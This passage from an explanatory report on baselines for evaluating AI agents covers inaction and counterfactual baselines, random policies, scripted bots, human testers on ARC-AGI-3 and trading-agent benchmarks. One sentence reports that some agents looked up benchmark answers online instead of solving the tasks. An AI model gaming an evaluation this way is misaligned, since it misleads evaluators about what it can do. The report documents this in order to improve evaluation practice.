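They also criticize the rollouts, because a jump looks terrible if the simulated agent does nothing after its first action and so never prepares to land. They suggest letting the agent continue with its current policy instead. Two papers use roughly this kind of comparison. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) changes only the first action, follows one fixed policy afterwards, and subtracts a reference forecast. The result is positive for future events that the action makes more likely and negative for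 those it makes less likely. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use software tools. It copies the environment at a given step, forces each permitted intervention in turn, and scores what follows under a frozen policy.

*Agents' Last Doubt* suggests that inaction should be one of the options. A controller trained on these comparisons got better at choosing between interventions, but intervening continuously lowered the benchmark score. When a rule returned control to the original agent after three repeated choices, the average score rose above that agent's own. The evidence comes from one simulated benchmark. The improved controller also made more critical errors than the agent it was correcting, so competence improved but safety did not.

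### Where doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but it is not always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car that stops steering on a highway, which will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had described a related problem in 2018. On a winding road, a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

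Their 2020 paper replies that the baseline represents what happens by default and needn't be safe. Bad outcomes that would have occurred without the agent shouldn't count against it. That seems right, but a no-op poorly describes the default when an agent has taken over from a human driver, who would still be steering if nobody had deployed the agent. The highway example is therefore a strong objection to a no-op baseline but a much weaker one to a baseline without the agent.

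Power grid control is a practical test of inaction as a baseline. An agent reconnects lines within substations so that no line carries too much current and overheats. The standard competition score gives 0 to an agent that never acts, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this agent a frequently used baseline. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) also normalizes one competition's scores so that the do-nothing agent gets 0 and an oracle, meant as an upper bound, gets 1.

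How hard the do-nothing baseline is to beat depends on the situation. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) says that beating it is not trivial, since leaving the network alone is usually the right decision. But in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the do-nothing agent performed worst of all the approaches in every environment. These findings are compatible because an operator can be right to wait at nearly every step and still lose the network by waiting at the one step where a line is about to overload. The system in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) accordingly uses its learned policy only when the network is in a critical state, and it did much better than doing nothing.

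Chaotic environments cause a different problem. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The world where Alice wins differs enormously from the one where Bob does, but almost anything could have had the same effect, so it would be odd to say that the AI had a large impact. Comparing probabilities across many possible worlds avoids this problem. Averaging scores over repeated runs, as in the first section's formula, avoids it too.

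Comparing averages can also hide an agent's effects. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10 percent of cases. The agent should let this happen in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90 percent. An agent that instead stops the person but breaks the vase itself in another 10 percent of cases would produce the same average. To tell the two agents apart, the evaluator has to give the agent and the baseline the same random events, which is feasible in a simulation but rarely outside one.

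Because "doing nothing" can be defined in many ways, an evaluator should choose a definition beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with charging for the risks of agents' actions, specifies the null action in the contract. This prevents the operator from waiting to see the charge and then picking the definition that makes it smallest.

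### Baseline value and orthogonal value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes an absent agent from an idle one mathematically. Researchers commonly describe an environment by its states, the available actions, and a transition matrix for each action, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An empty action is still an action with its own matrix, so this description has no matrix for a world without the agent. The paper adds a no-agent transition matrix, P∅, which covers everything that people and nature do if nobody deploys the agent.

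Starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, this matrix produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The baseline value is the expected worth of that sequence:

V∅ = E[r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …]

The reward r(s) is how much the designer likes state s, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later states less weight. The agent's value V has the same formula, but with the agent choosing the actions. If V is below V∅, deploying the agent did more harm than good.

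A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value without causing a catastrophe, so the definition needs a second reference point to measure how far an agent has fallen. Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected value of a sequence of states unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence must be statistically independent of r and follow the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest description as a computer program. They don't use the worst possible value because only a malicious and capable agent would aim for it. They worry more about an agent that pursues some other goal and destroys what people value along the way, much as people who cut down a rainforest hurt the animals without intending to.

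An agent's performance is then η-catastrophic, for a degree η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

At η = 0 the threshold is the baseline value V∅, and at η = 1 it is the orthogonal value V⊥. The definition makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, because people have usually spent a long time improving the world before the agent arrives.

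Their worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. Chance places one square to seek and one to avoid, and the reward is

r(s) = exp(−d₊² / 2σ²) − exp(−d₋² / 2σ²)

where d₊ and d₋ are the distances from s to the two squares and σ is 5. The reward is therefore close to 1 near the good square, close to −1 near the bad one, and close to 0 far from both. The starting state tends to be near the good square, which represents past human effort. Without the agent, the state moves a step closer to the good square with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put, which represents people continuing their work. The discount factor is 0.9.

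The orthogonal value is 0. Both special squares are equally likely to be anywhere, so the expected good and bad cancel for anyone who picks a square without knowing where the special squares are. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from staying in the starting state forever and about 3.7 from the improvement that people would go on to make. The threshold is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9 at a degree of one half, and about 7.0 at a degree of one tenth.

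In the same example, an agent's evaluation can depend heavily on what "doing nothing" means. A deployed agent's action determines where the state goes in this grid, so an agent that always chooses "stay" freezes the world and earns 4.1. The world earns 7.8 without the agent, so the idle agent's presence alone leaves people 3.7 worse off, which puts it at a degree of 0.47. If another agent achieves 5, an evaluator will report a gain of 0.9 when comparing it with the frozen world or an idle agent, but a loss of 2.8 when comparing it with the world without the agent.

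The grid shows how to calculate the two values, but losing 7.8 points on it isn't a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. To illustrate one, Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. They model the game as a billion cells with 440 possible contents each. One very simple distribution fills every cell at random, and another leaves them all empty. Both are very unlikely to produce a city, and the researchers argue informally that no program as short as the ones for these distributions could describe one. Falling from the baseline value to the orthogonal value therefore means losing the city. That is still much better than the worst case, which for their imaginary designer is a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders.

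The word "simplest" is the weak point, because the shortest program depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues concede that somebody could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though they consider such languages pathological. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given purpose, so in practice an evaluator would have to choose a plausible substitute and disclose it. For an agent that maintains a company's records, the substitute might be an empty database, and the baseline the records that the staff would have kept by themselves.

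### Three kinds of random policy

A random policy also needs an exact definition. A uniform random policy chooses each of n actions with probability 1/n. Random choice among valid actions gives equal probability to each action the rules permit in the current state, so the number of options can change from step to step. *RuleSmith* used an opponent that chose this way in its strategy game. A matched random policy randomizes only the choice under test, like the forecaster who issued as many tornado warnings as Finley.

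Even "uniform" is ambiguous when commands have details to fill in. Suppose a shop agent can wait, set one of 20 prices, or order any of 100 products in any of 10 quantities. If the random policy first picks one of the three commands and then fills in the details, it waits a third of the time. If it picks from all 1,021 complete commands, it places an order 98 percent of the time and will probably run out of money within days. For an agent that types its commands as text, choosing random characters would almost never produce a valid command. Such a policy usually has no effect beyond triggering error messages, so it is close to an inaction baseline.

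A matched random policy can show where an agent's advantage comes from. In the invented shop, the agent finished with 1,150 and inaction with 1,000. Suppose that a matched policy spends the same amounts on the same days as the agent but picks the products at random, and finishes with 1,060. Then

agent − inaction = (agent − matched) + (matched − inaction) = 90 + 60 = 150

The choice of products contributed 90, and ordering anything at all on those days and in those amounts contributed 60.

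This division is only approximate. After a few random orders, the stock differs from what it was in the agent's run, so an order that made sense for the agent on day 40 may not make sense for the matched policy. Some of the 90 therefore reflects how well the agent's orders fitted together. To find the value of one order, it is better to copy the simulation at that point, randomize only that order, and let the agent's own policy continue, much as *Agents' Last Doubt* does with interventions.

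### Why random action is not inaction

Random action approximates doing nothing in some environments but not in others, so Marklund and colleagues reject the random policy as a replacement for either the baseline value or the orthogonal value. In Minecraft, an agent that acts at random would almost certainly leave the world much as it found it, because demolishing a city takes a long series of coordinated actions and random movements mostly cancel out. The random policy's value there would be slightly below the baseline value and far above the orthogonal value. They add that in other environments random actions could change everything for the worse.

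An electricity grid is probably one of those other environments. Lerousseau (2021) explains in *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power* that switching off a line can only reduce the grid's capacity, so operators rarely do it except for maintenance. If a line melts, replacing it takes several weeks and can cost millions of euros. A policy that chose at random from a list of actions that included switching off lines would keep taking them out of service for no reason. Even a trained agent can cause similar trouble. In the 2019 competition, one team's agent acted constantly and went back and forth erratically when the grid was under load, and the organizers suspected that its actions were causing overloads.

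Irreversible actions do the most damage because a random policy has so many chances to choose them. If one of 50 actions ends the run, a uniform random policy has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step but only a 13 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. With five such actions, its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. An agent that has only learned to avoid these actions will look very good by comparison, although an agent that did nothing would also avoid them.

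### How the list of actions changes the score

The score of a random policy depends on which actions the environment's designer included. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and has two actions, working, which earns 2 points, and waiting, which earns nothing. The highest possible score is 200, inaction scores 0, and the random policy averages 100. An agent that works on 60 steps and waits on 40 scores 120. Now suppose the designer adds two actions that the agent never uses, either useless ones that earn nothing or harmful ones that lose 2 points each.

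| Available actions | Random score | Agent's lead over random | Agent's normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, wait | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Work, wait, two useless actions | 50 | 70 | 0.47 |
| Work, wait, two harmful actions | −50 | 170 | 0.68 |

The normalized score puts the random policy at 0 and the best possible result at 1. The agent does the same thing in all three versions, but its normalized score more than triples. In the harmful version, even an agent that waits for all 100 steps gets (0 + 50) / (200 + 50) = 0.20, the same score the working agent got in the first version.

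Useless actions pull the random score toward the score for inaction. This lowers the random score if random action was earning points but raises it if random action was doing damage, so useless actions don't always make an agent look better. Harmful actions can push the random score far below that of inaction. A test with many ways to go wrong therefore gives every competent agent an easy baseline to beat, which can distort comparisons between tests, including comparisons of the human-normalized scores common in video games.

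Restricting the random policy to valid actions removes impossible commands but not foolish ones, since emptying the bank account on the first day may be valid. The evaluator can at least publish the list of actions and also run an inaction baseline. If inaction scores higher than random action, it is the better lower reference, just as Murphy's forecasters preferred the most accurate naive method. Using inaction would lower the agent's score in the harmful version from 0.68 to 0.60. In the version with useless actions, random action still scores higher than inaction and the agent's score stays at 0.47, so the evaluator has to remove the useless actions from the list before drawing random ones.

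## Using scripted bots and people as baselines

People who didn't use an agent would probably run a simple program or hire somebody rather than act at random. They might use a fixed trading rule, a classical optimizer in science, or a penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission. Comparing an agent with programs and people is therefore more practical than comparing it with random play, but it leaves more room for error, because somebody has to write the program or choose the people.

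### What makes a scripted bot fair

A scripted bot is a fair opponent if it gets the same information, actions and budget as the agent, and if its author has put comparable effort into it. A bot that reads enemy positions from a game's memory has an advantage over an agent that only sees the screen. Unequal effort is easier to overlook. If a team spends six months on its agent and an afternoon on the bot, the agent will probably win, but the team won't know how well the bot would have done with six months of work.

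A 2021 competition in the computer game NetHack came close to meeting these conditions. The player has to descend through a dungeon of about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get back out, and a player who dies starts again in a new dungeon. Teams could write rules by hand or train a neural network. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report that all entries played the same version of the game with the full keyboard, and that the organizers ran the finalists through 4,096 games. Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times the median of the best entry in the neural track. That neural entry used a neural network only for fighting and hand-written rules for its other skills.

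The bots' programmers could write what human players already know into the rules. AutoAscend ate fresh corpses until it was full, and ate its rations when it was hungry and had no corpse. It prayed when it was fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. A network that learns by trial and error has to discover that a character starved because of choices it made long before.

The two sides' preparation was harder to equalize. The organizers gave the neural teams working networks to build on, while the bots' programmers started from nothing and often wrote thousands of lines of code. The result shows what each method achieved in about five months, but not whether a network with the bots' knowledge of the game would still have lost. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, explored this by training networks on recordings of AutoAscend's play. Their best network scored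 127 percent higher than earlier purely neural agents when it learned from recordings alone, but it still fell well short of the best bots. The paper gives the bots' original lead as more than fourfold instead of nearly threefold, perhaps because it leaves out the half-scripted entry.

A bot's usefulness as a baseline also depends on the measure its author designed it for. Since nobody came close to winning the game, the organizers ranked entries by median score. Some entries quit a game once they had reached a certain score, and others stayed on the safe upper levels, where they risked running out of food. AutoAscend was therefore a strong baseline for median score but a weak one for winning, since its score of 5,300 is only just above a beginner's, while people who win the game average 6.98 million.

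An older bot, BotHack, had won NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023) explains that it did so mostly through an exploit that no longer works in the current version. Using its old record as a baseline would therefore set an impossible standard for the agent. *LuckyMera* still ranked AutoAscend as the best open-source NetHack bot in 2023. All these comparisons are too old to show how a current language model would do against AutoAscend.

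### Search programs and early language models

Hand-written programs also beat early language models at ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation tried out six games in the summer of 2025 and released the full set in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and receives no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells, and then complete a series of increasingly hard levels (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

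*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that plays the trial games without any training. It divides the picture into blocks of a single color and picks out the ones that look like buttons. It also keeps a map of every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there. If the current screen offers a promising untried action, the program takes it. Otherwise it follows the shortest known route to a screen that does.

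They compared this program with random play and with the best language-model entry, an agent built on GPT-4.1 that wrote code to play the games. The agent was so slow that it took only about 4,000 of the 96,000 actions the contest allowed per game. The table shows how many levels each solved in the three private games, which entrants couldn't see beforehand.

| Program | 4,000 actions per game | 8 hours in total |
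|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 5 | 5 |
| Random play | 6 | not reported |
| Graph search | 10 | 16 |

The agent's score of 5 levels comes from a single run, so its one-level loss to random play means little. The search program's lead over the agent is more convincing, but its size depends on the budget. The lead is 5 levels when both get the same number of actions, which tests how well they use each action, and 11 levels when both get eight hours, which tests how far they get in a fixed time.

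In the official contest, the search program solved only 12 levels because a bug trapped it in a loop, repeating an action that reset the game. Rudakov and colleagues found the bug because the program was their own entry. When a bot is only a baseline, a bug in it makes the agent seem better, so the agent's developers have little reason to look for it.

Both winners of the trial contest also relied on wide-ranging search, and the designers made the full set harder to solve by search. They aimed for levels that a random policy would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, but tolerated lucky wins on the easy opening levels. They also changed the scoring so that a player who needs many more actions than a person gets almost no credit.

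ARC Prize's experience also shows why tuning effort matters. The foundation released a program that replays recorded human solutions to the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", apparently the same program, at 95.3 percent, although such a program would be useless in a game that nobody had recorded. The foundation also had outside researchers build harnesses (software that manages a model's memory and tools) after seeing only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. To be fair, an evaluator should let the developers of the bot and the agent practice on the same games, and then test both on games that neither has seen.

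### Trying again as a baseline

For an agent built on a language model, a useful scripted baseline may be a few lines of code around the same model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested three such baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests:

- *Retry* asks the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests.
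- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

They compared these with three published agents that debugged their programs, explored alternative solutions or reflected on their mistakes. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three. Two of the agents cost over 50 percent more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The agents' developers had credited their gains to planning and reflection, but none of them had checked whether asking again would work as well.

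Retrying works as a baseline on HumanEval because a program can run the example tests and immediately tell whether to try again. Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate agents may be useful on harder programming tasks. In an open-ended environment, retrying is often impossible. For example, an agent running a shop can't undo a bad order and repeat the week. The nearest equivalent there is the same model in a simple loop with the same tools. Comparing the full agent with this baseline shows what the rest of its design adds.

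Many of the same researchers later built a common test system for agents, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. They found that earlier work had tested at least four of these models with the same surrounding software on only two of the nine benchmarks, so fair comparisons were rarely possible. A difference between two published scores could have come from the model, the software or both.

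Their results suggest using the same model with less reasoning as another cheap baseline. Higher reasoning settings lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. On a test of scientific data analysis, the small model o4-mini scored 30 percent, the same as GPT-5, at about a fifth of the cost. The rankings of these 2025 models are out of date, but the comparison is cheap to repeat with newer ones.

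They also read the agents' logs and found that some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the tasks. In another case, test data had leaked into the software for a customer-service test, and the researchers had to discard results they had already paid for. Evaluators should read the baseline's logs too, because a baseline that uses a shortcut makes an agent that actually solves the tasks look incompetent by comparison.

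### Choosing and testing people

A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that evaluators report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, along with their results, working conditions and resources, and any differences between their test and the model's. It also recommends that evaluators without a human baseline explain why they lack one and offer another reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

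Whether an agent counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with. The usual references for the Atari game Breakout are random play, which scores 1.7, and a professional player, who scores 30.5. An agent that scores 45 gets (45 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 1.50 on the normalized scale, and many readers would call it superhuman. If the upper reference were a champion who scores 300, the same agent would get 0.15. Rudakov and colleagues cite EfficientZero, a learning program that averaged 194.3 percent of the human score on Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. That is fast learning, but the average can't show whether the program would beat the best human players.

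Familiarity with the job matters even among experts. Some evaluators rate an agent by how long people need to do the tasks it can complete. Suppose a programmer who maintains a piece of software can fix a fault in 20 minutes, and an equally good contractor who has never seen the code needs two hours. If an agent fixes the fault, an evaluator could say that it can do 20-minute tasks or two-hour tasks. The maintainer is the right baseline for a company that would otherwise give her the job, and the contractor is right for one that would have to hire somebody new. If an evaluator times contractors on some tasks and maintainers on others, the resulting figure won't fit either company's situation.

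An agent can beat a person in a short test and lose in a long one. The agent may do most of its useful work in the first hour and then repeat itself without making progress, while the person spends that hour reading and keeps improving for days. Recording both their results at several points is therefore better than picking one time limit, especially if nobody knows how long the real job would last.

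People also quit, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. *H-ARC* (2024) studied people solving the picture puzzles of the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and gave pessimistic and optimistic estimates to allow for those who dropped out. Suppose ten people start a puzzle, six solve it, two fail and two leave. The success rate is 75 percent among those who finished, 60 percent if the two who left are counted as failing, and 80 percent if they are counted as solving it. *H-ARC* reports both an average success rate and the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. If every puzzle had the results in this example, that share would be 100 percent. An evaluator who has only one of these two figures can easily mistake it for the other.

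The number of attempts also affects the comparison. *H-ARC* gives separate averages for one, two and three attempts, so a model can be compared with people at the same number of attempts. People don't always use their extra attempts well. About 8 percent of the wrong second and third answers repeated an earlier one.

### What ARC-AGI-3 takes from its testers

ARC-AGI-3 builds human results directly into its score. For each level that an agent completes,

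level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. Agents get a little extra credit for beating the baseline, up to a cap. The score for a game is an average over its levels in which later levels count for more, and levels that the agent doesn't complete score 0. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. If a person needs 40 actions and a search program needs 4,000, the program gets 0.01 percent, even though it gets full credit in a count of completed levels. In official tests, the evaluators stop the agent once it has used five times the human number.

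The foundation collected its human results from nearly 500 members of the public at a test center in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt, was prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and was cut off after 30. Like the models, they had no instructions and had never seen the game before.

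ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level of ARC-AGI-3 as the baseline, then switched to the median player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. If the second-best player needed 40 actions on a level and the median player needed 60, an agent that needed 60 would have scored 44 percent under the old rule and would score 100 percent under the new one. Across the whole benchmark, however, the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for people as well as for AI.

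The median covers only the players who completed the level. The forum post *momom2's shortform* objects that this guarantees high human scores, since the people who failed drop out of the calculation. The foundation's data support part of this complaint. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which 145 (42 percent) ended with the whole game solved. Every player solved one particular game, but only 2 of 14 solved another, so the baseline for that game's last level, which counts the most, depends on two people.

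The foundation claims that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one on their first attempt. The data support that claim, but they don't show that an ordinary person scores 100 percent. Headlines that compare 100 percent for humans with 1 percent for AI encourage that misreading.

The 42 percent probably understates what people can do. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although the players could have gone on for at least 20. Players were paid $5 for each game they solved and had 90 minutes, so it made sense to give up on a hard game and try an easier one. The foundation excluded some sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, but milder cases must have remained. A larger bonus for the hard games would probably have raised the human success rate. It might also have raised the baseline number of actions, because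 slower players would have finished more levels and been counted in the median.

### How the model's conditions changed the comparison

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

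OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's two scores differ because of the software around the same model. Comparing GPT-5.6's official 7.78 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent would therefore mix progress in models with a change of harness. Astra's 62.7 percent with the standard harness is still a large improvement over GPT-5.6's official score.

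Which harness is fairer depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. The standard harness has the advantage of treating models from different companies alike, which suits ranking them. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems closer to the testers' situation, because a person who works out a rule on one move still remembers the reasoning on the next. A harness that let the model write and run its own programs would give it too much help for that comparison. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness of this kind, where it built maze solvers and planning tools. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize advises treating those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

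With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. By this measure, it learned the games more efficiently than the median successful tester. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score counts only actions, not reasoning. Astra could reason at length before every move, while the testers had a time limit and a financial reason to hurry. With more time to think before each move, the testers might have needed fewer actions too.

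By November 2026, the top scores on the benchmark were at or near the maximum. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's results page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The page doesn't list the harness for each score, so an evaluator should check which one was used before comparing these figures with Astra's 62.7 percent. Programs built for the benchmark have also improved. According to Faisal, the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 percent and can run offline. A buyer with a narrow task of this kind should therefore still consider a specialized program before paying for a general model.

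### Whether human baselines are worth the cost

ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a human baseline needn't cost much compared with testing the models, though many evaluators skip one because people are expensive to test and models soon overtake them. If each of the nearly 500 testers attended once and received about $130, their fees totalled roughly $65,000, plus bonuses. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses, cost about $359,000. The estimate for people excludes staff and premises, and specialists would have cost much more than members of the public, but ARC Prize could reuse the human results for every later model.

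The cost comparison between agents and people is less clear. ARC Prize puts the testers' fee at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for a set of 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. That estimate may be useful for studying brain efficiency, but an employer has to pay a person's wages. On the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the comparison was already more favorable to AI. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task and solved 52.9 percent, while human testers received $5 per task plus a show-up fee of at least $115.

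A human baseline is still correct and useful for comparison after a model passes it, but a capped score doesn't distinguish between models that reach the cap. The complaint that human baselines soon go out of date confuses the baseline with the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that needs half as many actions as the median tester and one that needs a tenth as many can both score 100 percent. An evaluator can fix this by publishing the model's and the median tester's action counts beside the score, as ARC Prize did in part when it reported how many fewer actions Astra used.

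A baseline of current practice goes out of date as the people an agent might replace start using AI themselves. An accountant who worked with a spreadsheet last year may work with a language model this year. The evaluator can still use her old result to measure what an unaided person can do, but to judge whether the agent should replace her, the evaluator has to test her again with the tools she now uses, and the agent's lead may be much smaller.

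Detailed records let researchers revise a human baseline without testing people again. The foundation had kept the number of actions each player took on each level, so it could switch its baseline from the second-best player to the median player. It has also published all 342 step-by-step recordings from the public games, so anyone who objects to using the median of successful players can calculate a different baseline from the same people.

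## Choosing baselines for trading agents

Trading is one of the few open-ended tasks for which evaluators can calculate most baselines from records. They can use past prices to work out what any other portfolio would have earned on the same days, without running a parallel trial or hiring a person for comparison. This calculation assumes that the agent's orders were too small to move prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) makes this assumption for heavily traded shares such as Nvidia's, and it seems reasonable for the sums that test agents trade.

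Baselines for trading agents are easy to compute, so the hard part is choosing among them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applies most of the usual baselines to the same agents. Six models from four companies traded three stretches of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January 2 to November 11, 2026. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten of 56 large companies, and placed its orders after every fifth trading day. In 48 of the 91 runs, which Wang calls blind, codes replaced the companies' names and the dates so that a model couldn't easily use what it remembered about those years. The models were small or mid-size, and larger ones might do better.

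### Cash, an index fund and equal weights

Subtracting the return on cash removes the interest that the money would have earned without any investment decision. Evaluators differ on what cash earns. In Yu and colleagues' 50-day live test of 21 models, uninvested money earns nothing, while Wang credits it with the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the difference over 50 trading days is about 0.8 percent, and an agent that holds mostly cash loses nearly all of that if uninvested money earns nothing. Cash is the right baseline for an owner who would otherwise leave the money in a savings account. But beating cash takes no skill in a rising market, because almost any portfolio of stocks does it.

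For most investors, passive holding means an index fund. Wang uses SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Subtracting SPY's return from an agent's return adjusts for the market's rise or fall as if the agent had kept all its money in stocks, but on an average day in 2022, Wang's agents had only 44 percent of their money in stocks. SPY lost 18.6 percent that year, and all six models lost less on average, as would a portfolio of half SPY and half cash.

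An equal-weight portfolio puts the same amount into every stock that the agent may buy, so comparing the agent with it removes the effect of the stock list. Researchers often choose that list with hindsight. Wang's 56 companies are large today, so the list leaves out companies that were large in 2020 and have since shrunk. Holding all 56 in equal amounts returned 40.1 percent in 2020, compared with 17.2 percent for SPY. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 25.4 percent in that period, which was 8.2 points more than SPY but 14.7 points less than the equal-weight portfolio.

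The same problem appears in the agents' individual trades. Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, the stocks that Wang's agents bought beat SPY by 1.01 percent on average, but the stocks they sold also went on to beat SPY, by 0.94 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the purchases might therefore overestimate the agents' ability to pick winners.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found no backtest that reconstructed which companies were on the stock list at each date. One system, FinCon, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so news coverage during the test helped decide which stocks were eligible. The easiest way to correct for this is to use an equal-weight portfolio of the same stocks as the baseline, which gives the baseline the same unfair advantage.

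### Textbook trading rules

Comparing a trading agent with a simple trading rule, the financial equivalent of a scripted bot, shows how much the agent gained beyond what a few lines of code could have made. Wang ran five rules with the same stocks, costs and limits as the agents. The rules' buying signals were an upward trend, a sharp fall, a new 20-day high, a dip to the 50-day average price, and positive headlines. The trend rule, which compares moving averages of past prices, returned 19.0 percent in 2026 and 67.4 percent in 2020, more than any agent run in the same period.

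That is a poor result for the agents, but the trend rule was also the best of five rules in those two periods. The other four did much worse in 2026, returning between −6.5 and +4.9 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna beat all four with an average return of 7.8 percent. In 2022 the trend rule lost 5.9 percent and five of the six models did better. Picking the winning rule after seeing the results relies on hindsight. Wang recommends comparing future agents with a trend rule, which would be fair because evaluators would choose the rule before seeing the results.

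A rule must also be given the same information as the agent, at the same time. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock for one day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067 percent per trade when it could trade only at the next market opening after a headline was published. The difference came mostly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Matching by calendar date would therefore make a worthless rule look like a strong baseline.

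The comparison should also include trading costs, because an active agent that trades for free has an unfair advantage over a buy-and-hold baseline that hardly trades. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of an agent system called TradingAgents in which the Sharpe ratio (the return above cash divided by the volatility of that return) fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once trading costs were included.

### Beta, factor exposure and alpha

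If an agent keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash, its portfolio moves about half as much as the market. Investors call this sensitivity beta, so the agent's beta is 0.5. A portfolio can also lean toward a type of stock, such as small companies or recent winners, and earn whatever that type earns. These leanings are factor exposures. To measure them, Wang fits a regression to each run's daily returns:

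r − c = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + e

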